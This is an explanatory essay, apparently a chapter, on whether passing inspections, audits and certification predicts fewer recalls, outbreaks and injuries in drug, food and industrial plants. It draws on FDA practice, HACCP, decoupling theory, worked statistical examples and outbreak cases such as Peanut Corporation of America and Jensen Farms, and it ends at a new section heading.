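# Does process compliance predict real-world safety outcomes in high-risk technologies?

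## Process, outcome and how the link between them is tested

Process compliance means following a rule, a standard or a firm's own written procedure, whatever the result. Regulators and buyers rely on it heavily in industries where a failure can kill, such as medicines, food, chemicals and offshore drilling. They check whether a factory tested its equipment, trained its staff and kept its records, and they treat compliance as a sign that the factory is safe. Researchers can test this assumption by checking whether firms that do well in inspections, audits and certification later have fewer recalls, outbreaks, accidents and injuries than firms that do badly.

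Overseers check procedures mostly because they seldom see harm in time to act. Serious failures are rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to one firm, while procedures leave records that an inspector can read on the day of the visit. If compliance predicts safety, a regulator can use those records to act against an unsafe plant before anyone is hurt. If it doesn't, inspectors spend their time in the wrong plants and buyers rely on certificates that contain very little information about safety.

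### The basic terms

For example, a bakery that makes sandwiches for a supermarket may have a food-safety rule that staff must record the fridge temperature every morning. Recording it is process compliance, even if the fridge is too warm. The bakery's quality system is the whole set of procedures, records, checks and responsibilities by which it controls how it makes its product, including the temperature log and the supervisor's duty to throw out the chicken when the fridge fails. An inspection is an examination of the site by a public regulator, in this case the local health officer. A third-party audit is an examination by an organization other than the firm, its customer or the regulator. The supermarket might insist on one, and the bakery would often pay for it. If the auditors are satisfied, the bakery may receive certification, a formal statement by an outside body that the bakery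 meets a named standard.

All of that concerns how the bakery works, whereas an outcome measure counts harm or product defects, such as customers who fell ill or sandwiches in which a laboratory found Listeria. Recalls, in which a firm removes or corrects a product it has already sold, are also an outcome measure, but firms usually start their own recalls and so have some control over the count.

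US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of drug factories are a large-scale example of measuring process compliance. They assess plants against good manufacturing practice, the legal minimum for how firms make and check medicines. According to the FDA's *Overview of Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2023), investigators divide a plant's operations into six systems and always examine the quality system and at least two others. They list significant deficiencies on a form, and the firm has 15 business days to reply. The FDA then gives one of three grades. No Action Indicated and Voluntary Action Indicated both mean an acceptable state of compliance. Official Action Indicated means an unacceptable state and can lead to a warning letter or a ban on imports.

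Even an FDA warning letter is a finding about process. Most such letters do not rest on evidence that bad drugs reached the market, and such evidence is not required. Drug plants have several layers of control, so if one fails, another may still catch the faulty batch. The FDA wants the firm to repair the failed layer before a faulty batch gets through.

### Rules about steps, plans and results

What a firm must do to comply depends on the kind of rule. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. A prescriptive rule specifies an action, such as installing a scrubber to clean a power plant's exhaust. An outcome-based rule specifies a result and lets the firm choose the method, so a plant that faces a limit on sulphur emissions could install a scrubber or burn cleaner coal. Management-based regulation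 applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it.

Meat processing is a good example of management-based regulation. US inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant charts its production process and works out what could go wrong at every stage. It then picks the points where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each point, the plant sets a limit, decides how and how often to check it, and writes down what staff will do when a reading is outside the limit. Government inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the plant chooses its own limits and needs no advance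 approval.

Coglianese and Lazer think the case for management-based rules is strongest when the regulator cannot measure results cheaply, which makes outcome-based rules impractical, and when firms also differ so much or change so fast that no single prescribed technology would suit them all. Governments therefore have most reason to use management-based rules where they are least able to observe results. Researchers will also struggle to observe results there, which makes it hard to test whether compliance works.

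Some US regulators call their management-based rules "performance-based", which can mislead because it sounds like a guarantee of results. A committee of the US National Academies objected to this usage in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), because the rules require a management system but set no required level of safety, so an operator can comply fully and still have an explosion. In *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the committee classifies management-based rules as "means", together with orders to fit a particular valve. It classifies emission limits as "ends", but also broad duties, such as keeping a workplace free of recognised hazards, and liability for damage after the event.

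Some management-based rules require little action beyond planning. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals that Coglianese and Lazer describe requires large users to analyse how they use those chemicals and to plan reductions. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but firms can comply fully without carrying it out.

### From audit result to harm

For a good audit result to mean that compliance is keeping people safe, the result must reflect what the firm does from day to day, and what the firm does must affect harm.

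An audit stops reflecting practice when the records don't match the work. In the bakery, someone might fill in the whole week's fridge temperatures on Friday afternoon. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, a proposal for management-based rules on artificial intelligence, warn that firms can "go through the motions", producing the required analyses and plans as a formality. They propose auditing by regulators or third parties, which helps only to the extent that the auditor can tell a plan the firm follows from one that exists only on paper. Even when the records are honest, a visit covers only part of a site's work. An FDA investigator who covers the quality system and two others leaves three of the six systems unexamined.

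Researchers in medicine have questioned the link from practice to harm for longer than those in other fields. In 1966 Avedis Donabedian, who studied the quality of health care, divided it into structure (staff, training, equipment), process (what clinicians do for the patient) and outcome (what becomes of the patient). In his scheme, as *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery* summarises it, good structure should promote good process, which should in turn produce better outcomes. These links need evidence. Donabedian said a process measure must have "contributional validity", meaning that the care it records really does help patients. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* gives an example of doctors assuming this without direct proof. Surgeons commonly order a liver scan before operating on colon cancer because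 the result can change the treatment, but no randomised trial had examined whether the scan helps. A hospital could still score well for ordering it reliably.

Industrial safety rules often have a similar basis. The National Academies committee observed that rules requiring management systems rest on the presumption that steady attention to risk makes catastrophes less likely, even where nobody can demonstrate the reduction. That presumption may well be correct, but the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* notes a lack of systematic research on which types of rule work and under what conditions.

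An audit score can predict safety poorly even when it correlates moderately with actual practice and practice correlates moderately with safety. Suppose both correlations are 0.5, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. If practice is the only thing that connects the score to safety, and the relationships are roughly linear, the two correlations multiply, so the score correlates with safety at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

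### A thousand plants

Predictive validity is how well a score separates firms that will later have failures from those that will not. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 plants will have a serious recall next year. Auditors visit all 1,000 plants and flag 30 of those 50, along with 190 of the other 950.

| | Serious recall | No serious recall | All plants | Risk of a recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
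| Flagged | 30 | 190 | 220 | 13.6% |
| Passed | 20 | 760 | 780 | 2.6% |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

A flagged plant has a 30 in 220 chance of a recall, about five times the 20 in 780 chance for an unflagged one. This difference helps a regulator that has the staff to watch 220 plants closely. If it watched the flagged plants, it would cover 30 of the 50 future recalls, compared with an expected 11 if it chose plants at random.

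Yet 20 of the 50 recalls come from plants that passed. Each of those plants had a fairly low risk, but there were 780 of them. A buyer who learns that a supplier passed should lower the estimated risk from 5% to 2.6%, which is a useful reduction but still well above zero. Most flags are also false alarms in the narrow sense that 190 of the 220 flagged plants have no serious recall that year.

Another way to measure the auditors' skill is to compare one plant drawn at random from the 50 that will fail with one from the 950 that will not. The audit flags only the plant that will fail 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8), only the other plant 8% of the time, and both or neither the remaining 44% of the time. If ties count as half, the audit scores 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

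The share of failures that follow a pass depends heavily on how many plants pass. According to the FDA's slides, inspectors typically find over 90 to 95% of drug manufacturers compliant. If the auditors in the example flagged only 50 plants instead of 220, and flagged plants still ran the same fivefold risk, about 11 of the 50 recalls would come from flagged plants and 39 from plants that passed. So an audit can predict failures well across plants even when most of the failures that reach the news occur at plants that passed. A scandal at one certified factory is therefore weak evidence that certification is worthless, though even a strong average relationship doesn't guarantee any one factory's outcome.

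Researchers often report an odds ratio or a hazard ratio instead of the risk ratio, which is 5.3 in this example. The odds of a recall are the number of plants that had one divided by the number that did not. They are 30 to 190 among flagged plants and 20 to 760 among the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 6. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another at any given moment, counting only plants that have not yet had the event. It suits studies that follow plants for different lengths of time. If recalls arrived at a steady pace through the year, the hazard ratio here would be about 5.6. The three figures are close because recalls are rare. With risks of 50% and 25%, the risk ratio would be 2 and the odds ratio 3, so confusing the two would badly mislead a reader.

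### Prediction is not causation

The example does not show whether the audits prevented anything. The flagged plants would still have had five times the risk if the auditors had never shared their findings. The causal effect of an inspection, audit or required process is the change in outcomes that it brings about.

Now suppose they share the findings, and the flagged plants fix enough problems to avoid half of their recalls. Those plants then have 15 recalls instead of 30. Their risk falls to 6.8%, and the ratio of their risk to that of unflagged plants drops from 5.3 to 2.7. Anyone who judged the audit only by its predictions would rate it lower because it had helped prevent recalls.

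Compliance with an audited procedure can also predict safety when the procedure itself has no effect. For example, bakers who keep neat temperature logs may be careful people who also wash their hands, and the hand-washing may be what prevents illness. Neat logs would then predict safe sandwiches, but forcing careless bakers to keep neat logs would not prevent illness. An official can therefore rely on prediction to decide where to send inspectors, but needs evidence of a causal effect to decide what to require of everyone.

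Getting that evidence from ordinary records is difficult because regulators don't choose sites at random. The FDA's *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018), a manual for the agency's drug centre, describes the method for drug factories. Staff calculate each site's risk score from factors such as its compliance history, past recalls and other hazard signals, the time since its last inspection and the inherent danger of its products. Sites with higher scores go onto the list for routine inspection. The FDA removes sites last graded Official Action Indicated from that list and handles their re-inspection as part of enforcement. It also carries out "for cause" inspections when information warrants a visit.

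Troubled sites therefore get more inspections, and a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected sites makes inspection look harmful. In the example of the 1,000 plants, before any auditor has visited, a regulator might inspect the 200 that look most dangerous. Without inspection, 26 of those 200 would have had a recall, compared with 24 of the other 800. Inspection halves that 26 to 13. The recall rate is then 6.5% for inspected plants and 3% for uninspected ones, so inspection seems to go with about double the risk, although it prevented 13 recalls.

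Inspections also vary in depth with expected risk. The FDA (2026) began a trial of one-day assessments in April 2026, choosing sites partly by their earlier inspection results and excluding the higher-risk and more complex ones. By the end of that month it had completed about 46, most of them graded No Action Indicated. Those sites may well be in good order, but investigators spent less time there and expected to find less, so the grade is not equivalent to the same grade from a full inspection of a sterile-drug plant.

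An inspection grade can partly reflect past harm. Hogan Lovells' *FDA updates compliance program inspection manual for the QMSR age*, a law firm's note on the FDA's new instructions for inspecting device makers, reports that investigators must now consider complaint trends and recall patterns in every inspection. This is sensible, but it means that a bad grade partly restates a plant's earlier failures. If plants that have failed before tend to fail again, the grade will predict future recalls even if the inspector's reading of procedures adds nothing. Inspections also lead directly to recalls, because the FDA asks firms to recall failing product that its investigators find. A study that counts those recalls as later failures will overstate how well a bad grade predicts failure.

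Researchers can partly correct for these problems by comparing plants with similar recall histories and excluding recalls that the inspection itself triggered. But they can adjust only for what was recorded, and an employee's tip-off that prompted an inspection may not appear in any data set. The cleanest design assigns inspections to plants at random. The inspected and uninspected groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference in harm larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the inspections.

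## The case for trusting process compliance

People who trust process compliance usually start by pointing out that a laboratory testing a small sample of a finished product will nearly always miss a rare defect, even a deadly one.

### Why testing the product is not enough

Suppose a factory fills 10,000 vials with an injectable drug, and one vial in 1,000 contains bacteria, which makes ten in all. The laboratory picks 20 vials at random and checks them for growth. Each has a 0.999 chance of being clean, so the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.98. The chance of finding at least one bad vial is therefore:

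1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02

The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on sterile drugs uses this example to warn manufacturers that such a batch would pass 98% of the time. The test works much better when contamination is common:

| Share of units contaminated | Chance of detection with 20 units | Chance of detection with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

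Testing more vials soon becomes wasteful. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten bad vials, the laboratory would have to open about 2,600 of the 10,000, and opened vials can't be sold. Tablets pose the same problem. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* describes a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If 2,000 tablets in the batch were bad, it would still pass about nine times in ten.

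Passing a sterility test is weak evidence that a batch is sterile. According to the European Pharmacopoeia, quoted in BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing*, a satisfactory result shows only that the laboratory found no microbes in the sample it examined. A failure is much stronger evidence of a serious problem, because the test is so insensitive that it seldom detects a trivial one. The FDA expects a thorough investigation of any growth.

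These figures assume that the bad vials are scattered at random. A firm can improve its odds of finding them by sampling where they are most likely, and the FDA's guidance recommends taking vials from the beginning, middle and end of a run and after any interruption. But the firm then needs to know where its process tends to go wrong.

Controlling the process can give more assurance than any affordable amount of product testing. In its guidance on sterilisation, the FDA asks firms to show that an item has at most a one-in-a-million chance of carrying a living microbe. Nobody could check that by testing finished items, so firms place hardy bacterial spores in the parts of the steriliser that heat most slowly, run the machine and measure how fast the spores die. If an item starts with 100 spores and each minute of steam kills 90% of them, on average one spore is left after two minutes, a tenth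 of a spore after three, and a millionth after eight. The firm then has to show that every later load got at least the same heat for the same time, which thermometers can record.

That inference holds only while the machine, the load and the sensors stay as they were in the trial. The guidance therefore also calls for calibration, maintenance and written control of changes. If a calibration record is missing, the firm can't be sure that the steriliser reached the right temperature.

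### How the belief became law

US drug law took up this idea after two disasters. In October 1937, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths among patients who had taken a new liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide. According to the FDA, chemists at the American Medical Association found that it contained diethylene glycol, a poison. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring new drugs to be safe and manufacturing controls to be "adequate". Junod (2004), the FDA's historian, recounts in *God, Motherhood and the Flag* that the agency had no standard questions for judging adequacy until after a second disaster. In December 1940, the Winthrop Chemical Company began selling tablets of sulfathiazole, an antibacterial drug, that also contained the sedative phenobarbital. The tablets killed or injured more than 300 people.

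Swann (1999), in *The 1941 Sulfathiazole Disaster and the Birth of Good Manufacturing Practices*, traces modern production standards to that disaster. FDA investigators found many control failures in Winthrop's plant and serious irregularities in its recall. The agency then required detailed controls from every maker of sulfathiazole, and these became the model for all medicines. In 1962 Congress authorised the FDA to set good manufacturing practice and required regular factory inspections.

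Manufacturing controls directly address what happened at Winthrop, where a useful drug left the factory contaminated with another drug. They would not have made the elixir safe, because its recipe was poisonous and even a factory with perfect records would have produced poison.

Many firms struggled with the early rules, so the FDA began a programme of intensive inspections, some of which lasted nearly a year. Al Barnard, the official who described the programme's origin to the FDA, wanted inspectors to stay long enough to learn whether a firm could repeat its process consistently. Richard Williams, who left the FDA for a drug company in 1962, thought the rules had made drugs more reliable and wanted strict enforcement, since his company was trying to comply. He admitted that he might like the rules because he knew them so well. These recollections explain why people in the system believed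 in it, but they don't measure its effect.

The food industry came to process control through the space programme. In the early 1960s, the food company Pillsbury worked with NASA and US Army scientists on meals for astronauts. At first they tested the finished food, which destroyed it, and according to Food Safety Magazine, manufacturers had to test so much that little was left to eat. NASA was already asking its contractors to identify every point at which a spacecraft system might fail. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* describes how Paul Lachance of NASA and Howard Bauman of Pillsbury applied the same method to food. The result was the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points system (HACCP), which US meat plants later adopted.

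Regulation again followed disasters. After two people died of botulism from canned soup in 1971, canners themselves asked for regulation, which came in 1973. The meat and poultry industries lobbied for rules after an *E. coli* outbreak in 1993. Regulators extended HACCP to meat, poultry, seafood and juice within about a decade, and a 2011 law applied similar requirements to most other food producers.

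### HACCP for a beef patty

The National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods' *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997) sets out seven principles and uses frozen cooked beef patties as an example. A plant making the patties would first assemble a team, including people who work on the line. The team describes the patties and who will eat them, draws a diagram of every step from raw beef to frozen pack, and walks through the plant to check the diagram.

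Then the team analyses the hazards. Raw beef can carry dangerous strains of *E. coli*, and a grinder can shed metal. The team judges how severe and likely each hazard is and decides which ones the plan must control. Next it picks the critical control points, the steps where it can control each hazard. For *E. coli* that step is cooking in the oven, because freezing won't reliably kill the bacteria and some customers will barely reheat the patty.

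The team sets a critical limit, such as requiring the centre of each patty to reach 70°C and stay there for two minutes. Staff must monitor this limit with quick measurements, such as probing the temperature and checking the oven belt's speed, because growing bacteria in a laboratory takes too long to stop a bad batch on the line. If the oven runs cool, staff take the corrective action in the plan. The American Institute in Taiwan's *HACCP*, a US government explainer, suggests reprocessing the food or disposing of it. The plant must also find out why the oven ran cool.

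The last two principles cover verification and records. Verification includes testing the thermometers, occasionally testing patties for bacteria, and validating the plan, which means gathering scientific evidence that it would control the hazard if staff followed it. In this plant, someone has to show that two minutes at 70°C kills enough *E. coli* in a patty of that thickness, even at the coldest spot in the oven. The plant and its inspectors can use the records to check what happened between inspections. Jenny Scott, an FDA food-safety adviser, told NASA that inspectors used to see only what was happening on the day they visited, because plants did not have to keep safety records.

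### Why let firms write their own rules?

In this example, the plant chose 70°C itself. Coglianese and Lazer defend letting firms make such choices in industries where a regulator can't cheaply measure harm, or anything closely correlated with it, and where no single method would suit every firm.

Food and chemicals fit that description well. Perishable meat may have to leave the plant before laboratory results come back, and no laboratory test exists for the safe handling of chemicals. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, the US workplace regulator's rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 sites. Plants differ even within one company, and General Mills has a separate HACCP plan for each of the three North American plants where it makes Honey Nut Cheerios.

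The argument also depends on firms knowing more than the regulator about how their processes can fail. Coglianese and Lazer assume this for the sake of analysis, and a plant manager who has watched the same oven for years probably does know more. But that knowledge helps the public only if the firm has a reason to use it.

In one model, a firm decides first whether to study a risk and then whether to act on the findings. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save the firm $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will skip it if it costs more than that. A rule that requires only the study may then be enough, because the firm will adopt any change that saves it money. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals works this way, requiring facilities to write a plan but not to carry it out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying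 out at least some of the projects they had identified.

If there is also a 10% chance that the study reveals a change that benefits only the public, and the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million on it, the study's average value drops to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not do it. For hazards like this, the regulator has to require both the study and the repair, and must be able to check both. Coglianese and Lazer put food safety in this group. Investigators often can't trace an illness to one plant, so a careless plant may not pay for the harm it causes.

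### Limits that supporters accept

Supporters of process rules accept that following a procedure doesn't guarantee a safe product. The National Advisory Committee warns that if a plant gets the hazard analysis wrong, its plan will fail however well staff follow it. The process must also include a step that can control the hazard. NASA's food programme excluded foods without an adequate one, according to the Institute of Food Technologists' *HACCP Is Dead*. A company that sells raw minced beef can't apply that rule and stay in business. It has no cooking step, so it can reduce contamination but has to rely on its customers to make the meat safe by cooking it.

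Early US experience suggests that hazard analysis is also the part regulators find hardest to police. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether staff carried out the plan, and most lacked the expertise to judge its design, so a plant could have satisfied them every day while overlooking a serious hazard. Coglianese and Lazer add that a firm's superior knowledge can work against the public, because the firm can most easily leave out of its plan the hazards that only it can see.

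Good manufacturing practice is also only a minimum standard. The FDA notes that many drug makers exceed it, so compliance does not distinguish an adequate factory from an excellent one. US law classes any drug from a non-compliant factory as "adulterated", but the drug may still meet its specifications, and the FDA usually advises patients to keep taking it.

Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think such strategies should be used more, but doubt that their results will be large or reliable enough to make them the main means of environmental protection.

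### What the view predicts

If compliance is a sound guide to safety, plants that do badly in inspections should later have more failures than similar plants that do well. The gap should be widest for the harms that the procedures target. A poor grade at a drug factory should predict recalls for contaminated vials or mixed-up tablets, but not side effects from the drug's own chemistry. The kind of violation should also matter. An oven that never reaches its required temperature should be a worse sign than a missing signature on a training form.

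If required procedures prevent harm, harm should fall after a regulator introduces them, and fall more than at comparable firms the rule doesn't cover. It should also fall when a failing plant makes real repairs. *Salmonella* in US meat did decline after regulators introduced HACCP, though Coglianese and Lazer caution that the figures don't rule out other causes.

A modest correlation would not refute this view, because a plant's other controls should stop most violations from causing harm. The view would be much harder to defend if a study of many plants that included many failures found that serious violators had no more contamination or mix-ups than compliant plants.

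## The case that audits measure paperwork

Audit sceptics doubt that an auditor can tell whether a firm runs its steriliser well, though they can accept that a well-run steriliser protects patients better than any test of finished vials. An auditor sees a small fraction of a plant's working time and relies heavily on its documents. Firms can learn to produce documents that satisfy auditors but have little to do with how people work.

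### Rules that firms ignore and rules that don't work

The idea comes from sociology. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations adopt formal structures, such as departments, plans and procedures, because society expects a proper organisation to have them. They called these expectations "myths" because people take the value of the structures for granted, whether or not anyone has shown that they work. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive. A factory with a thick safety manual may win contracts more easily than one without, even if nobody on the factory floor has read it.

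The formal structures that outsiders expect an organisation to have may not suit its work. When they do not, organisations tend to "decouple" the two, keeping a manual that satisfies outsiders while staff do the job in their own way. Close inspection would expose the gap, so these organisations rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argues that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver. An organisation has to formalise its work before anyone can audit it, and this can distort the work. In a bakery, a cook who smells that the chicken is off protects customers but leaves no record for an auditor to check. A signed temperature log is easy to audit, so a manager who worries about the next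 audit will put more effort into the log.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule but doesn't follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but the rule doesn't achieve its purpose. They think means–ends decoupling is now more common and more damaging. It occurs where it is hard to tell whether the means produce the ends, and it leads organisations to grow more complex, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their main goals.

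Each kind breaks a different link between an audit result and harm. If the bakery's staff invent the fridge temperatures, the audit result doesn't reflect practice. If they read the thermometer at six every morning, but the fridge warms up only at lunchtime when the door is always open, the result reflects practice but the practice doesn't keep the chicken safe. A more suspicious auditor might catch the invented temperatures but would find nothing wrong with the real ones.

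Means–ends decoupling can be deadly. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013), a critique by food-safety specialists, describes a Maple Leaf Foods plant in Canada whose deli meats caused 57 illnesses and 22 deaths from *Listeria* in 2008. Federal inspectors had rated the plant satisfactory. It kept its records, trained its staff and ran more than 3,000 tests of the plant environment a year. Experts convened by the company concluded that the most likely source was its slicing machines. Staff had cleaned them as the manufacturer instructed, but meat residue remained deep inside. Some of the environmental tests had found *Listeria* in the months before the outbreak, but the company didn't recognise the pattern and had no duty to report it.

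Detailed checklists make auditors more consistent, but Powell and colleagues warn that relying heavily on them leaves auditors less able to judge the risks of a particular plant.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019) make a similar argument about workplace injuries in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They use "safety work" for an organisation's activities for managing safety, such as risk assessments and safety meetings, and "safety of work" for the actual prevention of injury. They argue that because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure, organisations offer evidence of safety work instead.

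In a talk to a forum of workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety* (2020), Provan and Rae explained the difference between the two. Rae named four things that directly affect whether people get hurt: their surroundings, the people near them, how they do the task and their tools. Safety work can help only by changing one of these. Training for new staff, for example, works only if it changes what a worker knows, the new knowledge changes what the worker does, and the new behaviour is safer. Written instructions have no such effect if nobody reads them. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

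According to Rae, firms have reasons to do safety work besides preventing injuries. They want to demonstrate safety to clients and inspectors, to show themselves that they care, and to keep a management system running. A firm that did no safety work would fail to convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and might have to stop operating. Rae accepts that safety work sometimes prevents injuries, but complains that there is very little specific evidence of when it does.

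Strict checking can also lead people to hide information. Field staff at one company told Provan that they would "only ever report things that we can't hide". An auditor might take that company's short incident log as a good sign.

Two studies of safety staff and auditors give some support to this view. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety. These professionals struggled to get physical safety work done within their organisations and often could not give an objective for their tasks. In *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, Bjelle and Sydnes found that companies in Norway managed safety largely through the experience of people close to the operations and formalised little of it, while auditors looked mainly at formal documents. Auditors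 who work this way can pass a dangerous plant with good files or mark down a safe one with thin files.

In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) examined 327 "corrective actions", the fixes that auditors ask firms to make. If an auditor finds a saw without a guard, the firm might have to fit one or revise its procedure on guards, but only fitting the guard removes the hazard directly. Hutchinson discussed the work on a podcast episode, *Do audits improve the safety of work*, and the episode notes describe a weak connection between audits and physical safety improvements. In *Twice as likely to die*, an article on auditing in New Zealand, Wassenaar (2024) cites the paper for the point that generic audit criteria can lead to corrections that miss the real problem.

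A list of corrective actions is good evidence of what auditors pay attention to but weaker evidence about injuries, because a revised procedure may lead someone to fit a safety guard a week later. Hutchinson's own answer to the podcast's question was tentative, beginning with "Possibly".

### Peanut Corporation of America

The best-known case against food audits concerns a peanut plant in Blakely, Georgia. On 27 March 2008 an auditor from AIB, a private auditing firm, rated the plant's overall food safety "SUPERIOR". The Peanut Corporation of America, which ran the plant, knew in advance when auditors would arrive. AIB's audits typically covered more than 300 items, but this auditor was an expert in fresh produce and, as Powell and colleagues recount from press reports, did not know that peanuts could carry *Salmonella*.

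Federal investigators later found the company's own test records showing *Salmonella* in its products as early as June 2007, nine months before the audit. Auditors can examine only what a company gives them, but an auditor who understood the risk would have had good reason to ask for those results.

In January 2009 the company recalled more than 3,900 peanut products. The outbreak sickened 691 people in 46 US states and Canada, and nine of them died. State inspectors had also found only minor problems at the plant. Employees called the plant "a dump" but did not take their concerns to officials before people fell ill. In Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third-Party Food Safety Audits*, Roy Costa, a food-safety consultant who co-wrote the critique with Powell, describes a very poorly maintained plant with a serious rodent problem and says the company knowingly shipped contaminated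 products.

Powell and colleagues report that customers' own audits identified problems at the company that the third-party auditors had missed. The case is therefore strong evidence against that particular audit, but weaker evidence that no audit could have worked. In 2009, the FDA published voluntary guidance on food auditors' qualifications and training, and by 2011 it was setting up a system to accredit them under a new food-safety law.

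### Jensen Farms

In 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, which grew and packed cantaloupes, a score of 96%, rated "superior". Days later, officials identified a *Listeria* outbreak from its fruit that killed 33 people. The FDA found that the condition of the packing line's conveyor had contributed substantially to the outbreak, and criticised the floors and waste water drainage. In the court case against the grower, Eric Jensen, the agency called the auditor's findings seriously deficient. The auditing company replied that the auditor had done his job "with great care".

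Both sides had a point, because the standard required very little on the hazards that mattered. According to Costa, it did not specifically require a sanitiser such as chlorine in the single-use water that washed and cooled the melons, and neither did FDA guidance at the time. He doubts that chlorine would have removed much *Listeria* once it had attached to the fruit. No recognised body had to approve the packing equipment, and there were no published guidelines for the building. Testing the equipment for bacteria was optional, though Costa thinks only a positive test would have alerted the farm.

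Buyers saw a score of 96%. If the FDA was right, the auditor missed violations and the score was inaccurate. If the auditing company was right, the farm met most of the standard, but that did not make the melons safe.

The scoring hides serious faults. In an example from Costa, a plant that reuses its washing water without properly checking that it is clean loses 10 points out of more than 1,000. A plant with four faults of that size would still score about 96%. A buyer can't tell from the total whether the plant lost points for untidy files or for water that could spread bacteria over a whole crop.

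Even an auditor who sees contamination can do little about it. Auditors have no power to stop production, their contracts forbid them to tell regulators, and the buyer may not get the report for several days. Costa objects that the court in the Jensen case nonetheless gave auditors a legal and moral responsibility to protect public health.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Both plants became famous because people died after a good audit. A well-rated plant that harms nobody attracts no attention. Powell and colleagues, despite their criticisms, point out that most commercial food businesses undergo audits or inspections, so almost any firm behind an outbreak will have had one. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) acknowledges a similar complaint from critics of his book, that it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome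 one is trying to explain.

As in the example of the thousand plants, most outbreaks can follow a pass because most plants pass. Suppose 95% of plants pass their audits. If audits are worthless, 95% of outbreaks will come from plants that passed. If audits are good enough that plants that fail have ten times the outbreak risk of plants that pass, about 66% of outbreaks will still come from plants that passed. Two outbreaks picked at random would both follow a pass about 90% of the time if audits were worthless and 43% if they were good, so finding two such cases would roughly double the odds that audits are worthless. But writers chose these two cases because they followed a pass, and they could have found two such cases whether or not audits worked. Adding more cases chosen in the same way doesn't solve this problem. One example is the 2010 *Salmonella* outbreak from Iowa eggs, whose producer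 also had a superior rating from AIB.

Accident investigations have the same weakness. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examined 44 major accident reports for what investigators thought audits could have done differently. The investigators described audits that concentrated on paperwork over operational problems, and audits that were "failing silently" by missing threats while praising performance. But nobody investigates the plants where audits had the same faults and no major accident followed. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?* (Le Coze and Dupré) calls this kind of problem the "retrospective fallacy" and gives it as one reason the debate over technological disasters remains unsettled.

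National statistics don't strengthen the argument. Wassenaar notes that New Zealand's workers were about twice as likely to be killed at work as Australia's between 2016 and 2022, despite a new legal duty on company leaders that many meet through audits. But New Zealand modelled its law partly on Australia's, and its rate fell by about a quarter over those years. The comparison can't separate the effect of auditing from other differences between the countries, and Wassenaar calls for more research on the link.

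Sceptics can concede all this and still make the narrower claim that the conditions that hid the trouble at the peanut plant are common in food auditing, including at plants that never have an outbreak. Costa writes that auditors rarely visit unannounced, sometimes give months of notice, and can't take their own samples. The firm can also restrict what the audit covers. The studies of corrective actions and of Norwegian companies also support the claim and didn't start from a disaster, although they didn't measure harm.

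Powell and colleagues think many buyers treat an audit as a full check of the process and the product, when it is only a snapshot. A single plant rated "superior" with *Salmonella* in its own test records is enough to prove those buyers wrong. In their 2013 critique, they found no study that had compared audit scores with outbreaks of foodborne illness, so neither critics nor defenders of food audits had good statistics. They did cite a ten-year study of US railways, in which high audit scores were partly associated with better legal compliance but not necessarily with better safety.

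The stronger claim, that audit scores contain no information about safety, would need evidence that plants with good and bad scores later fail at similar rates. Costa doesn't make that claim, and he thinks following the standards "undoubtedly" reduces the potential for illness, even though auditors often can't tell who is following them.

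## The case for judging firms by outcomes

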